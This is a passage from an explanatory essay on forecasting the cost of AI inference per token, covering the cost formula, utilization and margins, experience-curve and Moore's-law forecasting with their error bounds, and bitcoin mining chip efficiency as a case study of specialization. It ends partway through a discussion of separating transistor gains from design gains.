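# Forecasting the cost of AI inference from past generations of specialized chips

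## What a token costs to produce

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, read and write text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, gives the example of a model that might break "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". A developer first trains a model on enormous datasets. Each request after that requires inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. The developer pays for training before the first customer arrives, while the total cost of inference grows with every token.

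In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They found that weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

Each generation of chips has produced tokens more cheaply than the last. Hardware records go back further than records of token costs, so they can help forecast how much cheaper tokens will get. Three records matter here: bitcoin mining chips, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips, and earlier AI chips. An analyst can fit a curve to each record and extend it. Whether the extended curve is useful for forecasting token costs depends on the factors that link a chip to the cost of its tokens, and one short formula covers most of them.

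### Chips, nodes and memory

Inference consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once, while an ordinary computer processor performs a few. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one kind of task and is usually faster and more power-efficient at it than a general-purpose chip. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which the company has used internally since 2015, is an ASIC for AI arithmetic that can still run many different models. A bitcoin-mining chip is an ASIC that can perform only one fixed calculation.

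Chips improve in two ways. First, factories move to a newer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and usually cuts the energy each one needs. Second, designers arrange the transistors better for the job, so that the same number can do more work. A forecast has to treat these separately, because better transistors help nearly every chip, while a better arrangement may help only one kind.

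Data sheets tend to lead with peak computing power, the maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second, but memory often keeps the chip below that peak. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes two phases of a request. In the reading phase (prefill), the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, and computing power limits its speed. In the writing phase (decode), the chip produces one token at a time and must load the stored record of the prompt and the output so far from memory for each one, so memory speed is the limit. A chip with twice the peak computing power and the same memory may therefore write hardly any faster.

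### The formula

The cost of producing tokens on a chip is

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization) × 1,000,000

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilization is the fraction of the chip's full output that it actually delivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens per second. At full utilization it produces 18 million tokens an hour, at about $0.11 per million. If demand fills only half of its capacity, it produces 9 million tokens an hour, at about $0.22 per million.

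Since the factors multiply and divide, their yearly changes combine the same way. If a new chip cost 20 percent more per hour than the old one and ran twice as fast (invented numbers again), the cost per token would fall to 1.2 ÷ 2, or 60 percent of what it was. A forecast based only on chip prices would wrongly predict an increase in this example.

Some versions of the formula leave out utilization. In *Cost per million tokens*, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the public benchmark InferenceX, divides hourly cost by measured tokens per second, which already reflects the load during the test. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) includes utilization as a separate term, defined as achieved output divided by maximum output. Either version works, but it is a mistake to put a benchmark's best speed into the version without a utilization term and treat the result as what an operator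 pays.

### What goes into each factor

The hourly cost of a chip is mainly its purchase price spread over its working life. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this cost for one NVIDIA A800 GPU, priced at 120,000 yuan. Over three years of round-the-clock use, the purchase price comes to $0.64 an hour. Electricity adds $0.08 and maintenance $0.06, for a total of about $0.79, four fifths of which is the purchase price. The total leaves out the server around the chip, the network and the staff. Fuller estimates, of the kind described in SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership*, add those items along with cooling, buildings and financing.

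The cost of a GPU-hour depends heavily on how long the server is assumed to last. NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking* describes a hypothetical $320,000 server with eight GPUs, a four-year life and $7,500 a year in hosting and software costs, which works out at about $1.25 per GPU-hour. Over six years, the same server would cost about $0.87 per GPU-hour, some 30 percent less. Zhang and colleagues report that companies that own such chips write them off over five or six years, and that investors have questioned whether the chips stay economically useful that long.

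A chip's price reflects market conditions as well as technology. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that electricity and data-centre rent typically make up less than 20 percent of the total cost of ownership, and that the largest part is the chip seller's gross margin, which for some vendors reaches 75 percent of the selling price. Stronger competition could therefore cut the hourly cost without any better transistor, and scarcity could raise it. Renters also pay the chip owner's margin. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes a rent of $2 an hour for NVIDIA's H100 GPU, while Patil paid Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour for a version of the same chip. Everything else equal, a token costs three and a half times as much at the higher rent.

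The number of tokens a chip produces per second depends on the model, the software and, above all, how fast each user wants an answer. Operators process requests in batches. Larger batches increase the chip's total output but reduce interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising interactivity from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. At the hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour, the two settings cost $0.09 and $2.78 per million tokens. A chip therefore has no single cost per token, and a comparison between generations means little unless it holds interactivity fixed.

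The cost per token also depends on which tokens are counted. Generating an output token takes more chip time than reading an input token, so the cost per million output tokens is much higher than the cost per million tokens when input and output are counted together. Benchmarks report either figure.

Chip data provides no information about utilization, and Patil's measurements show how much it can vary. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, on one H100 and varied the number of requests per second. Each request was for 256 tokens.

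| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 |
| 10 | $0.79 |
| 25 | $0.37 |
| 200 | $0.31 |

The cost in the top row follows almost directly from the load, since one request a second yields about 255 tokens a second whatever the model, and the operator pays for the whole hour regardless. A large provider that pools the traffic of many customers should rarely run at so low a load. The bottom row is out of reach for interactive products because at 200 requests per second the slowest one percent of users waited more than seven seconds for the first word. Under the 0.3-second limit that Patil uses as an example for such products, the cheapest workable point he tested was the one at $0.37. An interactive service therefore has to leave some capacity idle, and the lowest cost on a benchmark chart is a lower bound on what it will pay.

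### Cost, price and the price of a fixed capability

The formula gives the operator's cost per token. The price customers pay also includes the operator's margin. Patel and colleagues compare the two for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The cloud company Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. They estimate from benchmark data that Crusoe's costs were at most $0.226 and $2.955, so the price was about six times the estimated cost for input and less than twice the estimated cost for output. The estimate ignores idle time, so the true margins were probably smaller. Outsiders can make such estimates for open-weight models because they can run the models themselves. For closed models, whose developers publish neither size nor serving set-up, such estimates are mostly guesswork.

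Price and cost can move separately for years. A provider may cut prices below cost to win customers, or keep a price steady while new chips halve its costs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that models already on sale became only about 7 percent cheaper a year.

Most of the dramatic figures in public discussion track the price of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a given test, rather than the cost of producing a token. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) used a score of 42 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a far smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached it for $0.06. Appenzeller calls this thousandfold fall a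 decline in "cost", though his data are list prices. He also notes that o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, was priced at $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch, so the price of a token from the leading model had not changed.

Better chips are one of six causes that Appenzeller lists for the decline. The others are lower-precision arithmetic, better software, smaller models that match older large ones, better training after the first phase, and competition among hosts of open models. Epoch AI, a research group, found rates of decline from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score chosen.

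The price of a given capability can vary between models because they use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Zhuang and colleagues gave the same 2,993 medical requests to two of their own models on the same pair of GPUs. The model that writes out long chains of reasoning produced more than four times as many output tokens and cost $3.47 to run, compared with $0.34 for the other (each at its own best setting). It also scored lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calculates the price of completing a benchmark by multiplying the tokens a model uses by their prices, whereas Appenzeller's and Epoch AI's figures are per token.

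### Which factor the hardware data reach

Each kind of hardware record bears on only part of this.

| Hardware record | Factor it informs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase price | Hourly cost | Chip life, financing, networking |
| Peak computing power per dollar | Hourly cost, and an upper limit on tokens per second | Memory speed, software, the model |
| Energy per operation | The electricity part of hourly cost | Everything else in the hourly cost |
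| Measured tokens per second on a named model | Tokens per second | Other models, other speeds per user |

The records for mining chips belong in the first three rows, as does GPU price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar of chip price. Past AI accelerators also have some data in the last row, though for fewer years. The rate of improvement can differ greatly between rows. Comparing two of its own generations on DeepSeek R1, NVIDIA reports that the newer one has twice the peak computing power per dollar and a cost per token 35 times lower. NVIDIA chose that comparison to make its new product look good, but even if the gap were much smaller, a curve through the second row would miss most of the fall in cost per token.

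A curve fitted to data on past chips can predict cost per token only if it tracks tokens per second as well as computing power, and if utilization is roughly steady or known. Predicting price per token also requires steady margins. Predicting the price of a fixed capability requires the most, because that price also falls whenever someone trains a smaller model that does the work of a larger one, which chip data don't record.

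## How experience-curve forecasts work

An analyst who wants to extend a record of falling chip costs can plot the costs against the number of chips made so far, or against the calendar. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, chose production. In 1936 he proposed that the cost of building a given model of airplane falls by a constant percentage each time the cumulative number built doubles. Economists have since found the same pattern, which they call Wright's law or the experience curve, in products from transistors to beer. In logarithms it is a straight line:

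log(unit cost) = constant + w × log(cumulative production)

The slope w is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^w, so the percentage saved per doubling is

learning rate = 1 − 2^w

A slope of −0.33, for instance, gives a learning rate of 20 percent. Fusion power plants have no production record yet, so *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does the reverse and converts an assumed learning rate for repeatable parts such as magnets into a slope.

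The calendar version goes back to Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalized Moore's law keeps only the steady yearly change and applies it to the cost of any technology, each at its own rate:

log(unit cost) = constant + drift × years

With natural logarithms, a drift of −0.10 means a fall of about 10 percent a year. This approximation is less accurate for fast declines, and a drift of −0.50 means a fall of 39 percent a year.

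Real costs miss both lines, and a forecaster has to decide what a miss means. Suppose a shortage pushes chip prices 20 percent above trend. If the line is fixed and misses are only scatter around it, next year's price should drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the miss as lasting:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + noise

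A random walk with drift starts every forecast from the latest cost and moves it at the average past rate. That rate is the total change divided by the number of years, so only the oldest and newest costs in the window affect it. On average, these forecasts came closer to later costs than the fixed line did, especially over short horizons. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write Wright's law in the same form, but replace the fixed drift with w times the year's growth in log cumulative production.

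### Why the two laws look alike

If log cumulative production grows by the same amount r every year, then under Wright's law log cost changes by w × r every year, plus noise. That is the generalized Moore's law with

yearly drift = w × r

Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The estimates of Lafond and colleagues show how closely it holds for three kinds of computer hardware and for solar panels. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

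| Product | Yearly drift in log cost | Yearly growth r | Slope w | w × r | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.849 | −0.494 | 44% |
| DRAM memory | −0.446 | 0.634 | −0.680 | −0.431 | 38% |
| Hard disks | −0.593 | 0.608 | −0.911 | −0.554 | 47% |
| Solar panels | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.380 | −0.121 | 23% |

The match is so good because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out jumps in yearly output. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation in which, if output grows by 0.30 a year in logs with yearly noise of 0.20, the growth of the running total has noise of only about 0.08. On a chart, such a total is hard to tell from a straight line in time.

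A good fit between cost and cumulative production can't show that production caused costs to fall. If transistor costs fell only because factories moved to a new process node every few years, regardless of sales volume, and sales happened to grow at a steady pace, the plot of cost against cumulative production would still be a straight line with a plausible learning rate.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) regard them as the two best statistical methods so far and leave open which is better. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the yearly trend continues. At current growth rates, however, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. With plausible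 slower growth, Wright's law gives $12 to $15. Forecasts for AI chips would differ in the same way if their production growth slowed.

### How large the error should be

The random walk has a practical advantage over the fixed line, which is that Farmer and Lafond could derive from it how wrong a forecast is likely to be. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes with yearly noise K,

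variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The t in the brackets comes from future noise. Each year adds a shock with variance K², so after t years the shocks have a total variance of K² × t. The t²/m comes from error in the drift, which the analyst estimates from m noisy changes. That estimate has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies it by t, which multiplies its variance by t².

Suppose an analyst has six yearly prices for a chip, which give m = 5 changes, with K = 0.15, and forecasts four years ahead (these numbers are invented). The bracket is 4 + 16/5 = 7.2, and the variance is 0.0225 × 7.2 = 0.162. The standard deviation is about 0.40 in logs, or a factor of about 1.5 either way. A forecast of $1.00 therefore has a range of roughly $0.67 to $1.50, and the outcome should fall outside it about a third of the time. This range is too narrow, because the analyst has to estimate K from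 the same five changes. Farmer and Lafond account for that with Student's t distribution, which gives a 95 percent range of a factor of about three either way.

The table gives the one-standard-deviation factor for other horizons, again with K = 0.15.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.79 |

A longer record greatly improves a ten-year forecast because it reduces the error in the estimated drift, which compounds over time. It makes little difference to a one-year forecast, where most of the error comes from that year's shock.

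A K of 0.15 is about right for solar panels, but computer hardware is noisier. Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, which would turn the four-year error factor of 1.5 into 1.9 and 2.8. They also found that across technologies the noise grows with the speed of improvement, by roughly 0.76 for each unit of yearly drift. Fast-falling costs are therefore the hardest to forecast precisely, but the forecasts are still informative. At their historical drift, transistors get about seven times cheaper in four years, so an error factor of 1.9 leaves little doubt that their cost will fall.

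### What happened when researchers tested the method on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting with only the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most of these are chemicals, and the rest include computer hardware, energy technologies, consumer goods and DNA sequencing. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the five most recent changes and forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's noise so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

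The pooled errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is apparently because shocks spill over from one year into the next, so an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. Recording a yearly average instead of a price on a fixed date can create this pattern by itself. Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries a share of each shock into the following year. A share of 0.63 made the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly every horizon. This adjustment raises the factor in the worked example from 1.5 to about 1.66.

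Farmer and Lafond estimated the carried-over share directly from the cost records and got an average of about 0.25, but their test of the error distribution rejected that value. They suspect the records are too short to estimate the share well. Until someone resolves this, forecasters are safer using the wider error.

They also varied m, the length of the history. Errors shrank as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology's rate of improvement stayed constant. This gives some support for fitting a technology's whole record rather than only the last few years.

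I would discount these results a little because of how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose full record showed a decline in cost, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The filter matters less for computer hardware, which has a long record of improvement, than it would for a new energy source.

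At long horizons, their errors were slightly biased towards forecasting faster progress than occurred, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. Other tests have found the opposite. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and curves based on both laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

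Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of hindcast on Wright's law. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric ranges because their production had not grown. Wright's law had a considerable advantage because each forecast used the cumulative production that actually occurred in later years. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually far off in the same direction. A real forecaster also has to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily erase so small a lead.

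Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had earlier found much the same in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was so close behind that the difference at long horizons was borderline significant. A formula based on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the final comparison. Results varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas, so the choice of historical record matters more than the choice of formula.

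When production grows steadily, the error formula for Wright's law is identical to the formula above. If production will grow faster than it did in the past, as it may in a booming industry, the error in w has a larger effect. In the worked example, doubling the growth rate quadruples the 3.2 to 12.8 and raises the four-year factor from 1.5 to about 1.85.

### Does production cause the decline?

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that ordinary experience curves mix up two effects. Production may lower costs, but lower costs also lead people to buy more, which raises production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) sets out his model. In another invented example, costs fall by 0.20 a year in logs for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows by 0.30 a year on its own, and each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 1 percent, so production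 grows by 0.50 a year. A regression of cost on cumulative production gives a slope of −0.20/0.50 = −0.40 and a learning rate of 24 percent, although production had no effect on costs.

This may be harmless in a forecast of next year's cost, provided demand keeps behaving as it did. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a larger building programme would make chips cheaper, because in this example it would not.

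Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American arms production during the Second World War, when price had little influence on demand because battlefield needs determined orders. Production also rose steeply and then dropped, so cumulative production no longer followed a straight line over time. Output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 units a month in September 1943 and then collapsed, while the hours of labour per car kept falling.

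They separated the effect of experience from that of a time trend in three sets of records:

| Wartime record | Size | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 series | 33% |
| Unit cost at an early and a late date | 523 products | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 10 series | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), like the earlier version of the paper, concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. I think the evidence is good that production has some effect, but much weaker on how large it is. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of experience disappeared when the analysis allowed each branch of the military its own time trend. Wartime factories also mostly repeated fixed designs, whereas chip makers replace theirs every few years.

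Forecasts depend on how much of the past cost decline came from production and how much from the passage of time. Take a technology like solar panels, with a drift of −0.12 and production growth of 0.32 a year, and suppose growth slows to 0.10. Costs would keep falling by 11 percent a year under Moore's law, but by only 4 percent under Wright's law. If half of the past decline came from production and half from time, they would fall by about 8 percent a year. Forecasters can't estimate the split from ordinary data because time and cumulative production move together too closely, which is also why the combined formula did so badly for Nagy and colleagues.

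Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a chemical company's products in 2000 and found the tightest link between production and cost where the company had run research projects on the manufacturing process. They argued that past production shapes expected sales, which in turn decide where research money goes. If so, cumulative production is a stand-in for research. It can still be useful for forecasting while that connection lasts, but the connection could break in an industry where firms spend on research well ahead of sales, since costs could then fall before the production that supposedly explains them. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing substantial improvement in technologies with little accumulated production, which supports the plain time trend.

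### Breaks, floors and short records

Trends sometimes reverse. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, in part because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. Someone extending the curve in 1970 would have been wrong for decades. Farmer and Lafond do not model such reversals. They argue that several technologies in their data went through one, so their measured errors already reflect the effect, and that the forecasts remained useful. That holds on average, but the forecast for a single technology can be further off.

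A total cost can also reach a floor when one component stops falling. McNerney and colleagues found no long-term trend in the price of coal, so even if plants became cheaper again, the price of coal would eventually set the cost of the electricity. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect something similar for wind power. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen, which implies a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

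The hourly cost of a chip has the same structure. By Zhuang and colleagues' figures for the A800, even a free chip would cost about $0.15 an hour to run. A faster chip spreads the cost of electricity and maintenance, as well as its purchase price, over more tokens, so this floor limits savings from cheaper chips but not from faster ones.

Most of the technologies in these studies have between 10 and 40 years of data, and AI chips are at the short end of that range. No one can estimate how much a single technology's shocks carry over from so few points. Farmer and Lafond therefore pool the data, assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random walk and differ only in drift and noise. They call this assumption bold, but it lets a forecaster with ten years of chip prices use error bars estimated from 53 other technologies, and there are few alternatives.

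### What counts as experience for an AI chip

Wright's law requires a measure of cumulative production. For a car model, the number of cars is enough, but for AI chips an analyst could count chips, total computing power, dollars spent or tokens served. The learning rate depends heavily on this choice, because w is the yearly drift divided by the yearly growth of the chosen measure.

Suppose that the cost of a unit of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. Each year the industry sells 1.4 times as many chips at a price 1.25 times higher, so spending grows 1.75-fold and computing power sold grows 2.5-fold. Tokens served grow tenfold. (All of these numbers are invented, but they are consistent with each other.)

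| Measure of experience | Yearly growth | Slope w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.4× | −1.06 | 52% |
| Dollars spent | 1.75× | −0.64 | 36% |
| Computing power sold | 2.5× | −0.39 | 24% |
| Tokens served | 10× | −0.15 | 10% |

The same cost history gives four learning rates, depending on how output is measured. All four reproduce the 30 percent annual fall in cost as long as growth continues, so the fit can't show which is right. Combining a learning rate for one measure with a growth forecast for another is a mistake. For example, applying the 52 percent fall per doubling of chips to the growth in computing power would predict a fall of 62 percent a year, more than double the true rate.

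Each measure has a defect. A count of chips treats a small old chip and a large new one as equal experience. Computing power is partly circular, since a better design both raises the total and lowers the cost per unit, so the two would move together even if nobody learned anything from making chips. Dollars depend on the seller's margin as well as on output. Tokens are the least directly tied to chip production and the most exposed to Nordhaus's objection, because people have an obvious reason to use more tokens when they are cheaper. The traffic that Zhang and colleagues recorded on the OpenRouter marketplace grew about 35-fold a year, from a tiny base. With growth that fast, even a rapid fall in cost would look like a learning rate of a few percent.

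Cumulative production should include everything made before the record begins, but that amount is usually unknown. Lafond and colleagues estimate it by assuming that earlier production grew at the same rate as later production. If output is 100 in the first recorded year and grows by half each year, the missing production is 200. Including it, the running total grows from 300 to 450 in the next year, a factor of 1.5. Without it, the total grows from 100 to 250, a factor of 2.5, and the estimated learning rate is much too low. When production grows slowly, the correction can be very large. Milk production grows by less than 1 percent a year, so the estimated earlier production is huge and the total hardly ever doubles. As a result, milk gets a learning rate of 83 percent, while its cost measure improves by 2 percent a year.

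For AI accelerators, the analyst has to decide whether to start counting cumulative production from the first TPU, the first data-centre GPU or the first GPU of any kind. The choice depends on how much of what a firm learns on one generation carries over to the next. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study of memory chips found strong spillovers between firms, including across borders, but found carry-over between generations in only two of seven cases. Adding every generation of accelerator into a single total assumes full carry-over, which the memory-chip evidence supports only in part.

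## What mining chips show about specialization

Output is harder to define for AI chips than for bitcoin-mining chips, where it is easy. Bitcoin has a public ledger of transactions, and computers around the world compete to add the next block to it. The first to find an input that SHA-256, a fixed scrambling formula, turns into a small enough number earns new bitcoins and transaction fees. Miners can't work out such an input in advance, so they try one after another. Each try is a hash, and a terahash is a trillion hashes.

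Efficiency also has a single measure, joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses for a trillion tries, so a lower figure is better. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, which documents an index of bitcoin's electricity use, gives the example of a 1,000-watt machine that performs 10 terahashes a second and therefore uses 100 J/TH.

Mining provides the cleanest record of what specialization does for a chip. A hash computed in 2013 is the same product as one computed in 2026, whereas tokens from two different models are not. Each attempt at a hash is independent of the others, so the chip needs almost no memory. No customer is waiting for an answer, and owners can run their machines at full load day and night. Comparing mining chips therefore doesn't involve the choices of model, batch size and interactivity that complicate every comparison of AI chips.

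### From ordinary processors to ASICs

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) traces mining hardware from 2009, when people mined on the central processors (CPUs) of personal computers. By October 2010 they had begun to use GPUs, and in 2011 they moved to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Manufacturers announced the first mining ASICs in 2012 and delivered them in 2013, and these soon made all the earlier hardware obsolete.

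The first Bitcoin mining ASICs used old manufacturing technology. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* dates ASICMiner's 130 nm chip to December 2012 and Avalon's 110 nm chip to January 2013. By then, the 130 nm node was more than ten years old. In October 2013 the Swedish company KnCMiner introduced a 28 nm chip, so mining hardware caught up on roughly a decade of manufacturing progress in ten months. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, reached 16 nm in 2016. After that, mining chips could improve only about as fast as manufacturing technology did, and Cambridge Judge Business School puts the most advanced ones at 3 nm by 2024. A curve fitted to the catch-up period would overstate later progress, because the catch-up could happen only once.

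### The machines and their dates

Published efficiency figures for the early machines differ. TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain’s S23 Rollout* (2025) gives 1,200 J/TH for the first bitcoin ASIC, launched in 2013. But MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* lists the Block Erupter, a USB stick that ASICMiner shipped in mid-2013, at 336 million hashes a second on 2.5 watts, which works out to 7,440 J/TH. (MiningBoard prints a figure a thousand times higher, and its claim of an 827,000-fold gain since then should be 827-fold.) So 1,200 J/TH was the efficiency of one of the better machines of 2013, and the true starting point was less efficient.

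The forecast below depends on when Bitmain's Antminer S9 became available. Bitmain says that it launched the machine in May 2016, and Coinspeaker's *Bitmain Launches Antminer S9, the World’s Most Power Efficient 16nm Bitcoin Miner* reported a price of $2,100 with shipping from 12 June. Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S9 (11.5TH)* gives June 2016, but its *Bitmain Antminer S9*, a page on the faster 14 TH/s version, gives November 2017. The dates probably differ because Bitmain kept selling new versions. All of them were rated at 98 J/TH, so June 2016 is the right date for when buyers could first get that efficiency. Bitcoinist's launch review allowed for up to 7 percent more power at the wall socket.

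The next machine in the series is the S19 Pro of May 2020, at 29.5 J/TH. ASIC Miner Value, a database of mining machines, lists a Bitmain model with the S21 XP's specifications, released in September 2024, at 13.5 J/TH. Two machines are candidates for January 2026. WhatToMine's *Bitmain Antminer S23 Hyd* lists the water-cooled S23 Hydro at 580 TH/s on 5,510 watts, or 9.5 J/TH. A reseller listing, Vipera's *Bitmain Antminer S23 318TH/s Mix Jan Batch*, gives the air-cooled S23 as 318 TH/s on 3,498 watts, or 11.0 J/TH. Water cooling alone saves about 14 percent, and the earlier machines all use fans, so the air-cooled S23 is the fair comparison.

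| Machine | Date | Cooling | J/TH | Yearly fall since the previous air-cooled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ASIC of 2013 | mid-2013 (assumed) | air | 1,200 | |
| Antminer S9 | June 2016 | air | 98 | 57% |
| Antminer S19 Pro | May 2020 | air | 29.5 | 26% |
| Antminer S21 XP | September 2024 | air | 13.5 | 17% |
| Antminer S23 | January 2026 | air | 11.0 | 14% |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | January 2026 | water | 9.5 | |

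These are manufacturers' ratings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance adjusts such ratings with experts' help before using them, because real consumption varies with conditions and settings.

### A forecast made in May 2020

Suppose an analyst in May 2020 drew a line through the S9 and the new S19 Pro. Energy per terahash had fallen from 98 to 29.5 joules in 3.9 years, a drift of −0.307 a year in logs, or 26 percent less energy each year. January 2026 was 5.67 years away, so the forecast is

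29.5 × e^(−0.307 × 5.67) ≈ 5.2 J/TH

The air-cooled S23 uses 11.0 joules per terahash, about twice as much. Since 2020, energy use per hash has actually fallen 16 percent a year, or 18 percent if measured to the water-cooled model.

The result is sensitive to where the record starts.

| Start of the record | Yearly fall to May 2020 | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual (air-cooled) ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
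| S9, dated June 2016 | 26% | 5.2 J/TH | 2.1 |
| S9, dated February 2017 | 31% | 3.6 J/TH | 3.0 |
| 1,200 J/TH in mid-2013 | 41% | 1.4 J/TH | 7.8 |

Misdating one launch by eight months changes the forecast from 5.2 to 3.6. The longest record gives the worst forecast, although Farmer and Lafond found that longer records help on average. Its extra years include the rapid move from 130 nm to 16 nm, and the trend line extends that pace into a period when mining chips had no old nodes left to skip.

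Taken alone, a miss by a factor of 2.1 is unremarkable. With the noise typical of transistors, the random-walk error formula gives a one-standard-deviation factor of about 2.4 for a forecast this far ahead from four years of data. It is more worrying that the yearly fall has shrunk in every interval in the record. If the underlying rate were constant, the fall should have been faster in some intervals than in the one before. The last interval covers only 16 months and two products, so the 14 percent could easily be off by several points, but the slowdown between 2016 and 2024 does not depend on it.

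People closer to the industry made a similar mistake over a much shorter horizon. In April 2025, Cambridge Judge Business School published forecasts that machines then in development would reach 5.5 J/TH by the end of the year. It also noted that efficiency gains had become more incremental as chip features approached the limits of manufacturing, though they had picked up again since 2023. Bitmain, which supplied 82 percent of the hardware in the school's survey, followed in January 2026 with the S23 Hydro at 9.5 J/TH.

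### Better transistors or better designs?

The slowdown would be easier to interpret if one knew how much of the earlier progress came from the factories and how much from the chip designers. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, worked out a way to separate the two. They define

specialization return = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

In an invented example, a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one, and having more and faster transistors would account for a factor of 10. The specialization return is then 12 divided by 10, or 1.2, which means the designers got 20 percent more speed from the same transistor capability.

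To estimate the denominator, which is the difficult part, Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted a model to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model takes a chip's process node, area, clock speed and power budget and estimates what its transistors could deliver regardless of the task. If the manufacturer does not disclose the transistor count, the model infers it from area and node. It then limits how many transistors can work at once, because a chip that draws too much power overheats. For example, a very large 5 nm chip could have about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm one without a power limit, but only about 300 times within an 800-watt limit.

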